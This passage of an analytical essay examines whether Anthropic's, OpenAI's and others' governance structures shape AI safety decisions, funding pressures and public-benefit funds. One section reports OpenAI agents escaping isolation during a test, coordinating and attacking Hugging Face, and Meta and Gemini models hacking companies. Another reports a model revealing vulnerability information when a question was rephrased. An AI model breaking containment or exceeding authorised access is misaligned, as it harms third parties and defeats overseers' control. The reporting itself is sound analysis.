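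Anthropic has added a rule that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E voting stock, according to Rijo. Since that stock has no financial value, the rule would do little to prevent a mass departure like the one OpenAI's staff threatened.

### SoftBank's deadline

In the spring of 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The restructuring would remove the cap on investors' returns.

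SoftBank's condition put explicit pressure on OpenAI, with a sum of money and a deadline attached. But OpenAI had proposed a restructuring before the deal and wanted one for its own reasons, so SoftBank may have hurried the change more than it caused it. The condition also did not settle who would control the company. In May 2025, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank still completed its investment that December.

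The deadline may even have given the attorneys general of California and Delaware more leverage to seek stronger safety terms. OpenAI needed them not to object, and each month of negotiation brought it closer to losing $20 billion.

### xAI drops its benefit status

Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation in March 2023. It had given up that status by May 9, 2024, but the change attracted no public attention until CNBC reported it from state records in August 2025. At the time of the change, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission.

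Later in May 2024, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. Nobody has produced a document or a witness to show that investors demanded the change, though the timing is consistent with it. Musk controlled the company and may simply have found the status inconvenient. Whatever the reason, his control did not preserve the status, because a founder's control protects a mission from investors only while the founder wants to keep that mission. xAI merged with X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026.

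### Anthropic's bills

Anthropic went public with about $900 billion in contractual commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Most are spread over many years, but Zinner puts the amount due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, at $70.7 billion. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Four quarters at that level would bring in $67.2 billion, so Anthropic has to keep growing to cover these payments from revenue, even without counting salaries.

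Anthropic's early commitments to buy computing capacity have so far worked in its favor. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its revenue a year later. Revenue had grown faster than the cost of the capacity the company had reserved. If sales fell, these commitments would hurt Anthropic, because its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly while some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others, which could force it to repay debts early and endanger its access to computing power.

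Several of the companies that collect these payments also own Anthropic's stock and finance its purchases.

| Company | What it supplies | Stake in Anthropic | Further financing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Computing power | 14.6% | Up to $25 billion, as of June 2026 |
| Google | Chips and computing power | 13.4% | $10 billion, with conditions |
| Broadcom | Computing equipment | About $1 billion of stock bought at the IPO | Up to $42 billion in notes to cover rent |
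| AMD | Chips | $2.5 billion of stock bought at the IPO | Up to $2.5 billion as its chips are delivered and deployed |

All of these shares are non-voting, so the suppliers' leverage comes from their contracts. Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets under the agreement Rijo describes. Broadcom's notes replace rent that Anthropic owes on its equipment. They normally carry 9% interest, but 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

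Revenue targets make caution more expensive. In the earlier example, a six-month delay costs the firm $4 billion in profit. If the lost sales also made the firm miss a target that would have released $10 billion in financing, it would have to find that money elsewhere, with less revenue to show other lenders. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether a delay of that length would make it miss one.

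Zinner points out that although the suppliers' rights could all be used to punish caution, this does not prove that anyone has used them that way. No public evidence shows that Google or Broadcom has withheld money over a safety decision.

In the one reported case of a supplier acting on a safety concern, the supplier pushed for more caution. Fortune (2026) recounts media reports that Amazon's researchers tested Anthropic's Fable model after its release and found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House, and export controls on the model followed. This seemed to go against Amazon's financial interest, since more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter came from Anthropic. Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, or thinking of its own competing AI business.

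The episode fits poorly with the idea that suppliers who own shares always push for speed. Amazon had a claim on 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Adding it Up*), so it had the most to gain from rapid growth. Broadcom owns little stock but may lend Anthropic up to 42 times what it paid for that stock. By the chapter's reasoning, it should therefore care more about whether Anthropic survives to repay the notes, although it also profits from selling more equipment.

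### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns investors that it may put its mission ahead of profit, but also that it may put profit first. It says its safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. But it also says its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, whose capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

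One of the warnings concerns Anthropic's dispute with the US government. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, because these could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since divided over the designation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic sees a risk of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

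Such warnings protect the company, since a stockholder who bought after reading them can hardly claim to be surprised by a costly refusal, but they don't commit it to refusing anything. Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI, suggests a more useful test of whether the company has set aside the money for a pause. He would have the chief financial officer work out what a 90-day delay would do to cash, customers and pay before the board approves a launch. The board's authority to order a delay has little practical use if it learns only after the approval that a delay would cause a financial crisis.

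### Investors in other benefit corporations

Conventional, profit-seeking venture capital firms have invested in PBCs. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found such firms among the investors in about 300 Delaware PBCs, which had raised roughly $2.5 billion in early-stage investment by the end of 2019. This suggests that the legal form alone does not drive investors away. But the firms may not have worried about the duty to balance because they understood how little it would constrain the companies they backed. The total was also tiny by AI standards, since Anthropic owes 28 times as much in a single year.

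The Associated Press story carried by ABC News cites the software company Veeva Systems, the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker as examples of listed PBCs. According to the story, stockholders generally don't prefer the form, because it gives the board more power. Veeva's stockholders nonetheless overwhelmingly approved its conversion in 2021. Lemonade and Warby Parker faced a harder test when they lost most of their market value between 2021 and the end of 2022, as many young technology companies did. Both were still PBCs in November 2026.

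A falling share price therefore doesn't necessarily make a company give up its status. It's harder to tell whether it makes the directors care less about the public benefit. Selling glasses, for example, rarely conflicts with a duty to help people see, and none of the three companies has had to decide whether to shelve its most profitable product because it might kill people.

### The case that Anthropic can afford to ignore investors

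Outside investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders, and suing the trustees is also difficult. According to Sharma, an outside investor or group can sue them only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but their non-voting shares would not count.

Anthropic also has a lot of cash. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, and that the IPO and the private sale added about $117 billion, for a total of $248 billion minus whatever it spent in between. Its contractual payments are $70.7 billion a year, or about $17 billion over 90 days, so it could pay for the delay in Sharma's test about 14 times over without selling anything. It could also easily afford the hypothetical six-month delay, which would cost $4 billion.

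The IPO also removed some of the conditions on Anthropic's funding. At the closing, Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion that they would otherwise have provided later, if Anthropic met certain requirements. In *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, SAN expected a listing to make the company less dependent on Google and Amazon in particular, because it could raise money from the public.

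Strong demand let Anthropic price the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Investors paid this despite the shares' weak voting power, the dispute with the government and the warnings about existential risk. They may still have paid less than they would have for shares in an ordinary corporation, as Axios had suggested some might, but any discount was too small to stop Anthropic from raising what it needed.

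This is a good argument for the next year or two, but it is weaker over the life of the contracts, because $248 billion is only about 28% of $900 billion and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need still more computing power. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new stockholders. Strong demand for a fast-growing company's stock can disappear after two disappointing quarters. The founders would keep their votes but would still need money for computing power. Their freedom to be cautious is greatest now, and they could preserve more of it by signing fewer contracts that require payment whatever happens.

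### Would competition do the same without investors?

A developer with no investors would still face competition, which might weaken its commitments. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the Associated Press that competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, might lead American companies to rethink their guardrails. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that slower AI development might benefit the world if its peers worldwide agreed to it and somebody could enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company believes it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and a charity in the same position might believe that too.

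The six-month delay can show how much of the pressure comes from each source. The delay costs the firm $4 billion and prevents $10 billion in expected harm, of which the firm itself would bear $2.5 billion. A firm that considers only its stockholders' interests releases the model immediately, whatever its rivals do. Now suppose that a firm has no investors and counts harm to others as heavily as its own losses, and that the delay prevents no harm if a rival releases a similar model during the six months.

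| Chance that a rival releases a similar model | Expected harm the delay prevents | Net benefit of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $10 billion | +$6 billion |
| 30% | $7 billion | +$3 billion |
| 60% | $4 billion | None |
| 90% | $1 billion | −$3 billion |

The firm without investors delays if it puts the chance below 60% and otherwise releases the model, as the stockholders' firm would. Removing the investors therefore changes the decision when the developer has a clear lead, but not when a rival is close behind, because competition alone is then enough to make the firm release. The assumption behind the table is harsh, since two dangerous models may well be riskier than one, and in that case the firm without investors should wait even with a rival close behind. A developer that wants to release a model anyway also has a strong incentive to overestimate how quickly its rivals will catch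 up.

Competition also pushes AI developers to seek investors. OpenAI's founders turned to investors after deciding that they could not keep up on donations alone. A charity with a large endowment could decide to fall behind and spend its money on safety research. Anthropic would find that much harder, because it has promised about $900 billion in the expectation of staying near the front.

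## Have these structures changed what AI developers do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed or withheld models over safety concerns, but there is little evidence that their legal structures were the reason. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, where the Foundation's safety committee has asked for delays and got them. Anthropic's managers appear to have made its best-known cautious decisions themselves. In February 2026, the company dropped a promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would hold back any model it could not make safe enough.

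To count as evidence that a structure works, a decision should disadvantage the company, serve public safety, and be one that the same people would probably not have made in an ordinary corporation. The last condition is the hardest to check. The invented figures below compare 100 developers that have a mission guardian with 100 otherwise identical developers that don't.

| Decision | With a guardian | Without one | Decisions due to the guardian |
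| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withhold a model that can break into most computers | 90 | 75 | 15 of 90, or one in six |
| Shelve the best product for a year over a disputed risk | 40 | 10 | 30 of 40, or three in four |

If most companies would withhold a model anyway, one company's decision to withhold it reveals little about the effect of its governance structure. A decision that ordinary companies would rarely make would be much better evidence.

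### Anthropic holds back Mythos

In early 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April the company gave the model to a few partners to help them strengthen their defenses, instead of selling it to the public. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer had initially kept from the public altogether.

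The restriction loosened fairly quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) described a gradual expansion later in April. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that by June Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public and providing the less restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners.

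Anthropic probably lost money by waiting to release its most capable model. In the prospectus, as quoted by Gadinis, its founders say they held it back until they had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". They have an interest in sounding principled, but investors could sue the company if it had made up the claim. The delay also served public safety, since criminals could have used the model against almost anyone.

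It is much less clear that Anthropic's structure influenced the decision to withhold the model. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic bases the decision on the results of its security tests. According to a footnote, the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The section explaining the decision does not mention the Trust.

An ordinary company would also have had good reasons to wait. Gadinis points out that Anthropic's biggest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, and that it sells them trust and predictability. Those customers would have been among the first targets of anyone who misused Mythos. He contrasts Anthropic with xAI, which relies heavily on advertising and so has more to gain from a less restrained chatbot.

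GPT-2 is in one way a better example of a developer's structure affecting its decisions. OpenAI, then still a charity without investors, withheld the model on a vague suspicion that it was dangerous, which few profit-seeking companies would have done. The model turned out to be harmless. But OpenAI also had no customers waiting for GPT-2, so it lost little by withholding it.

### What the trustees are known to do

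Reports describe Anthropic's trustees mainly as advisers. According to Kahn, they advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the trustees often attend board meetings and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Neither report names a decision that the trustees' advice changed.

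The trustees may still have influenced the Mythos decision. Advice usually leaves no public record, and managers who know the trustees can replace directors have reason to listen to them. But their advice probably matters less on technical questions. Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed the Trust's influence in 2026 and thought the Trust represented foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI.

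### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the US government, described in the previous section, hurt the company more visibly. It began with a refusal that also served people outside the company, because Anthropic wanted to keep its models from being used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The PBC form probably made little legal difference, because the board of an ordinary corporation could have defended the refusal as a way to keep employees' and customers' trust.

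Google, an ordinary corporation, made a similar choice in 2018. Employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the pledge in 2025. The government never tried to cut Google off as it did Anthropic, so Google's refusal was easier. Still, the case suggests that a company's structure may affect how long it keeps refusing more than whether it refuses, though Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old.

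The structure could still have helped without anyone using it. Anthropic's directors knew that investors could not easily replace them, which may have made the loss easier to accept. If so, the structure worked as intended, but outsiders cannot tell this apart from the founders' own determination. Founders who care about safety are more likely both to create a trust and to refuse a contract, so the two would occur together even if the trust had no effect. Anthropic had already held back its first Claude model in 2022, a year before the Trust existed.

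### Anthropic drops its promise to hold back alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is its voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed that promise.

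Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

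Part of the old promise remains in commitments that depend on competitors. The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
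| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

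In the previous section's example, a developer that cared equally about everyone would delay its model for six months if it had a clear lead, but not if a rival was likely to release something similar. Anthropic's new policy follows roughly the same logic, which makes the change easier to defend as a sincere attempt to reduce risk. But a company that cared only about profit would also like the new policy, because it usually commits the company to less.

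In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had basically given up hard barriers to releasing models and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He appreciated that the company withdrew its promise openly instead of quietly breaking it later. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would make a large sacrifice to keep it.

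The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic allowed widespread staff use of an early version of Mythos Preview. There is no evidence that the old rules would have prevented this, though the timing looks awkward. Anthropic judged the model's catastrophic risks to be low, and for the first time it spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before allowing widespread internal use.

The revision is the closest thing to a public test of the Trust, and it reflects poorly on the Trust. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trustees. In February, the directors elected by the Trust were not yet a majority of the board. According to Kingston, Anthropic did not announce that they had become a majority until April, when Vas Narasimhan joined. If the trustees had filled their seats as soon as they were entitled to, their directors could have blocked the change. But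 the trustees may have agreed with it.

### A new approval for the Trust

The new policy gives the trustees a power they do not have under the charter. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve the report and make the final decision on plans that depend on it. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that competitors' models pose anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports also let the company signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it proceeds.

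Trustees could use this power to stop the company from excusing a dangerous model by citing its rivals. But managers can avoid the vote by concluding that the model is safe enough on its own merits, as they did with Mythos Preview. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds, and how it would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the Trust. The board can also amend the policy after consulting the trustees, so it could remove this power without their consent.

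In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened the trustees' position somewhat. They can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, they must approve the reviewers, and the company has to brief them regularly. These rights would let trustees who lack technical expertise get a second opinion. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still normally make the final decision.

### Slowing down together

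In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole AI industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He acknowledged that commercial incentives can make the risks worse.

His plan has three steps. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, points out that Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with a desk, a badge and a laptop. The other two steps are requests to everyone else. Mowshowitz found the same position in Anthropic's IPO filing.

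Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken. The principles include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making automating AI research the core of its business plan. Amodei is therefore asking governments to limit something his own company intends to pursue as long as its rivals can.

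This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company can sensibly support a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic made its appeal while it was ahead of its competitors and preparing its IPO, and he questions whether the industry should police itself at all. A leading company also has less to lose from a slowdown that keeps its competitors behind.

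Support for a slowdown does not seem to depend on corporate form. Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's proposal, although Musk's SpaceX has no mission guardian and his xAI gave up its public benefit status. It would be much better evidence of a structure's effect if a company slowed down alone while it still had strong rivals. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to do that.

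### OpenAI's delays and the July break-in

Zico Kolter testified that his safety committee at OpenAI, which has formal power over releases, has used that power to request delays. No comparable testimony exists about Anthropic's trustees. The committee's requests clearly concerned safety, and they came from the governance structure rather than from the managers who wanted to sell the models.

The delays are limited evidence of the committee's influence because, by Kolter's account, nobody resisted them. If the managers thought the requests were reasonable, they might have delayed the models anyway after hearing the same concerns from their own safety staff. A long delay that Altman had openly opposed would be far stronger evidence, since he normally makes the final decision on releases. The committee also existed before the restructuring of October 2025, so some of the delays may predate the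 current structure.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". In September Altman also cited safety work when he put off the company's IPO.

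The safety committee's part in the response is unclear. The committee had authority over development as well as releases, so it could have demanded better isolation before the test. A part-time committee that mainly reviews finished models could easily miss such a problem. The company had other reasons to take the break-in seriously, including bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits, and California has since sued it.

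Developers organized as ordinary corporations had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents. Neither a benefit charter nor a mission guardian prevented such incidents, and companies without them also acknowledged theirs.

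### What Google and Meta do without these structures

Google and Meta also adopted many of the safety practices that Anthropic and OpenAI are known for. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, all four signed the same voluntary commitments to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Google had introduced its framework for managing these risks a few days before the summit, and Meta published one in February 2025. California now requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks, whatever their corporate form.

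Anthropic may deserve some credit for its rivals' safety frameworks. According to Gadinis, it published the first policy that tied safety tests to a model's capabilities, and two rivals adopted similar frameworks within months. If its structure helped it write that policy, part of the benefit appeared at other companies, and comparing Anthropic with Google would understate the structure's effect. But the policy came out in September 2023, when the Trust was new, so the founders' convictions seem a more likely explanation.

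A company also gives up much less by publishing a framework than by following it when a profitable model fails a test. The similarities among the four companies are therefore weak evidence of which of them would accept a large loss. They do suggest that customers, employees, reputation and regulation can lead companies to adopt the less demanding safety practices without changing their corporate form.

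Meta has created an independent Oversight Board with a much narrower remit. The board decides whether particular posts should stay on Meta's social networks, and Meta has promised to follow its rulings. Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the board, argues that AI needs at least as much accountability, and before a catastrophe happens. The board cannot replace Meta's directors or stop a model. According to Weinberg and Pau, Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes, so he can choose the directors himself.

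### Evaluators, auditors and the power to pause

Better information would make these comparisons easier. Gadinis thinks monitoring is Anthropic's weak point, so he wants an independent evaluator. He also notes Anthropic's warning that it may lose sight of its own processes because Claude writes most of its code, a danger that will probably grow.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports meet some of this need. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing blacked out and publish their disagreements. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and their income cannot depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the trustees ask for one, or if a highly capable model's report leaves out information that outside researchers would need. Reviewers also have 30 days to comment, so their findings may arrive after the board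 and the Trust have decided.

Sharma is more concerned with what happens after somebody finds a problem. He imagines a company that has already promised a model to customers and reserved the computing power for it when the safety team asks for more tests. The tests would delay the release and make the company miss its revenue target. He asks who can insist on the delay, and whether that decision would stand if the chief executive objected.

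His test has three parts. The company should specify who can order a pause, what evidence triggers it and who can override it, and should record the reasons for any override before the release. It should have enough money to sustain a pause, as Anthropic currently does. Managers who bypass a safeguard should face consequences. Anthropic's rules are incomplete on the first part because they specify who approves a Risk Report but leave room for dispute about when the board and the Trust must agree.

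Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Reuters reported the deadline on December 3 and said that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31. The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Unlike Gadinis's evaluator, they would cover ordinary corporations as well as PBCs, so the audits could produce comparable findings about both, which is their main advantage. The main weakness is that the promise is voluntary and the companies choose their own auditors.

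Some critics want a stronger guarantee. Just Security argues that internal accountability often falls short, citing Anthropic's scaling policy. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill under which outside experts would judge whether each AI company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The article predicts that the bill would create a market for independent verification, which could draw expertise away from the developers, who now have most of it.

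These outsiders would answer Sharma's question only if they could stop a release or persuade somebody who can. The structures could make a real difference here. Suppose auditors find the same serious flaw in a model at each of three companies just before the end of a quarter, and each chief executive wants to release the model anyway. At OpenAI, the Foundation's committee could halt the release. At Anthropic, the trustees could press their directors to stop it and replace most of those who refused. At Meta, the directors could object, but the chief executive controls their seats.

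## Do these structures share the gains or pay for the losses?

Anthropic and OpenAI have committed stock worth hundreds of billions of dollars to charitable and other public purposes, but none of these commitments gives a person injured by the companies' AI a right to compensation.

A company can lower the risk of a disaster, share the profits from AI or compensate the people AI harms without doing the other two. In the first section's invented example, releasing a model is worth an expected $5 billion to the firm and costs outsiders an expected $15 billion. If a charity owned 20% of the firm's stock, its share of the gain would be $1 billion, which it could spend on cancer research. But the firm would still profit from the release, the chance of disaster would still be 1%, and the charity would owe the victims nothing.

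### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million at the start could therefore receive up to $1 billion, so the cap would hardly have mattered if OpenAI had become an ordinary successful company. OpenAI designed it for a future in which AGI earned more than any company ever had.

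OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company's stock instead. Sam Altman had argued in May 2025 that the cap made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

A cap and a stake divide profits very differently. Suppose investors have put in $10 billion and can receive at most an average of 20 times that, or $200 billion. In the invented figures below, the investors and the nonprofit are the only owners.

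| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with the stake than with the cap unless profits exceed about $270 billion. The change gave the nonprofit wealth it could use much sooner, but investors would get most of the proceeds if the company were extremely successful. Sharing would also matter most in that case, because a company that earned $10 trillion from AI would probably have replaced a great deal of human work. With its warrant for more stock, the Foundation could recover part of what it gave up.

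The Foundation's equity was worth about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, were worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total made it the largest charity in the United States, according to the headline of Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The equity figure implies that the whole company was worth about $540 billion. OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by December 2026, so the stake has probably gained a lot of value since the end of 2025.

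So far the Foundation has given away very little of this. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or $1 for every $4,000 it owned. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because it received the stock only two months before the year ended and cannot easily sell shares in a private company. Its grantmaking has since increased. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million. At the restructuring, the Foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", which includes protecting society from AI's dangers. At the recent rate, approving that much would take about 17 years.

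The Foundation's board chooses the recipients, and most of its members also sit on the company's board. Charity law requires them to spend the money on the Foundation's mission, and an attorney general can sue if they use it to enrich OpenAI's investors. But because that mission is to benefit all of humanity, no particular person has a claim to the money. If an OpenAI agent wiped out someone's savings, that person could apply to the Foundation for help, but the Foundation could refuse.

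### Anthropic's Fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on October 18, 2026, a month before its shares began trading. Lichtenberg reports that the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of its stock, into the Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the $83 offer price.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's board can add another 2% of the shares to the stake for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The board does not have to add any. An addition would cost other stockholders little compared with what they had gained. If a company worth $100 grew to $150 and the Fund's share rose from 5% to 7%, the other owners' holdings would still grow from $95 to $139.50.

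Anthropic might use the Fund for large donations to nonprofits or for direct payments to particular groups. Its main example of such a group is workers whom AI harms. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and thinks bolder measures may be needed. A fund that holds Anthropic's stock suits this purpose well, because if Anthropic became enormously valuable by making models that could do most people's jobs, the Fund would have the most money when those people most needed it.

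The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, and the only uses of the stock it has ruled out are lobbying and political donations. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). An owner can normally decide who runs its subsidiary, so Anthropic's board presumably has the final say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would then have some influence through the directors it elects.

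Anthropic's ownership of the Fund also makes the gift less final than OpenAI's. Stock that a company's subsidiary holds is economically much like stock the company has not yet issued, so the other owners give something up only when the Fund sells or donates its shares. Charity law stops the OpenAI Foundation from returning its stock to OpenAI's investors, but it does not protect the Fund's stock in the same way. Anthropic may have written restrictions into the Fund's documents, but a company can usually rewrite the rules of a subsidiary it controls.

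The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That stake was worth about $112 billion at the offer price, more than the Fund holds. About half of Anthropic's employees also take part in a program in which the company matches the stock they pledge to donate, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic says these commitments together cover roughly 20% of its shares, or about $280 billion at the offer price.

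Each founder presumably decides where the money goes and when. The pledges are also harder to enforce than the Foundation's duties. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a specific charity, especially if the charity has relied on it, but a general promise to give money away has no recipient who could sue. Breaking a public pledge would hurt a founder's reputation, but that may not be enough to make founders keep their word. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, according to the Associated Press, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

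Founders alone choose which causes their donations support, so even if they give away every dollar they promised, the money might not go to the causes that the people who bear AI's risks would prefer. A founder might reasonably think that medical research does the most good, while someone who lives near a vulnerable power plant would rather have better cybersecurity. Sarah Kreps, the Cornell professor, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley who are convinced their work is good for humanity might not ask how to measure public benefit.

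### Gifts that shrink in a disaster

All of these gifts depend on the price of the donors' own stock, so they lose value when the company gets into trouble.

| Anthropic's share price | Public Benefit Fund | Stock the co-founders have pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $83 | $70 billion | $112 billion |
| $41.50 | $35 billion | $56 billion |
| $8.30 | $7 billion | $11 billion |
| $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last row is the one that matters after a catastrophe. A company's stockholders get paid only after everyone it owes, including people who have won damages from it. If a disaster costs more than the company has, its stock is worth nothing. If Anthropic cannot pay victims in full, they therefore cannot expect the rest from the Fund, because the Fund's shares would already be worthless. The OpenAI Foundation would have the same problem if OpenAI caused the disaster, though it could still help the victims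 of another company's model.

The Fund could reduce this danger by selling its shares while they are valuable and buying government bonds. But it would give up any further growth in the shares' value, and $70 billion would cover only 3.5% of a $2 trillion disaster. The bonds would still belong to a subsidiary of Anthropic, so the company's other creditors could probably claim a share of them.

Donors avoid this problem if they spend the money before a disaster. A grant that helps hospitals secure their computers keeps its value even if the donor's stock later falls, and it might prevent some of the harm. This is a good reason for the Foundation to speed up its spending on AI resilience, and for Anthropic's founders to give early.

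### What the injured can claim

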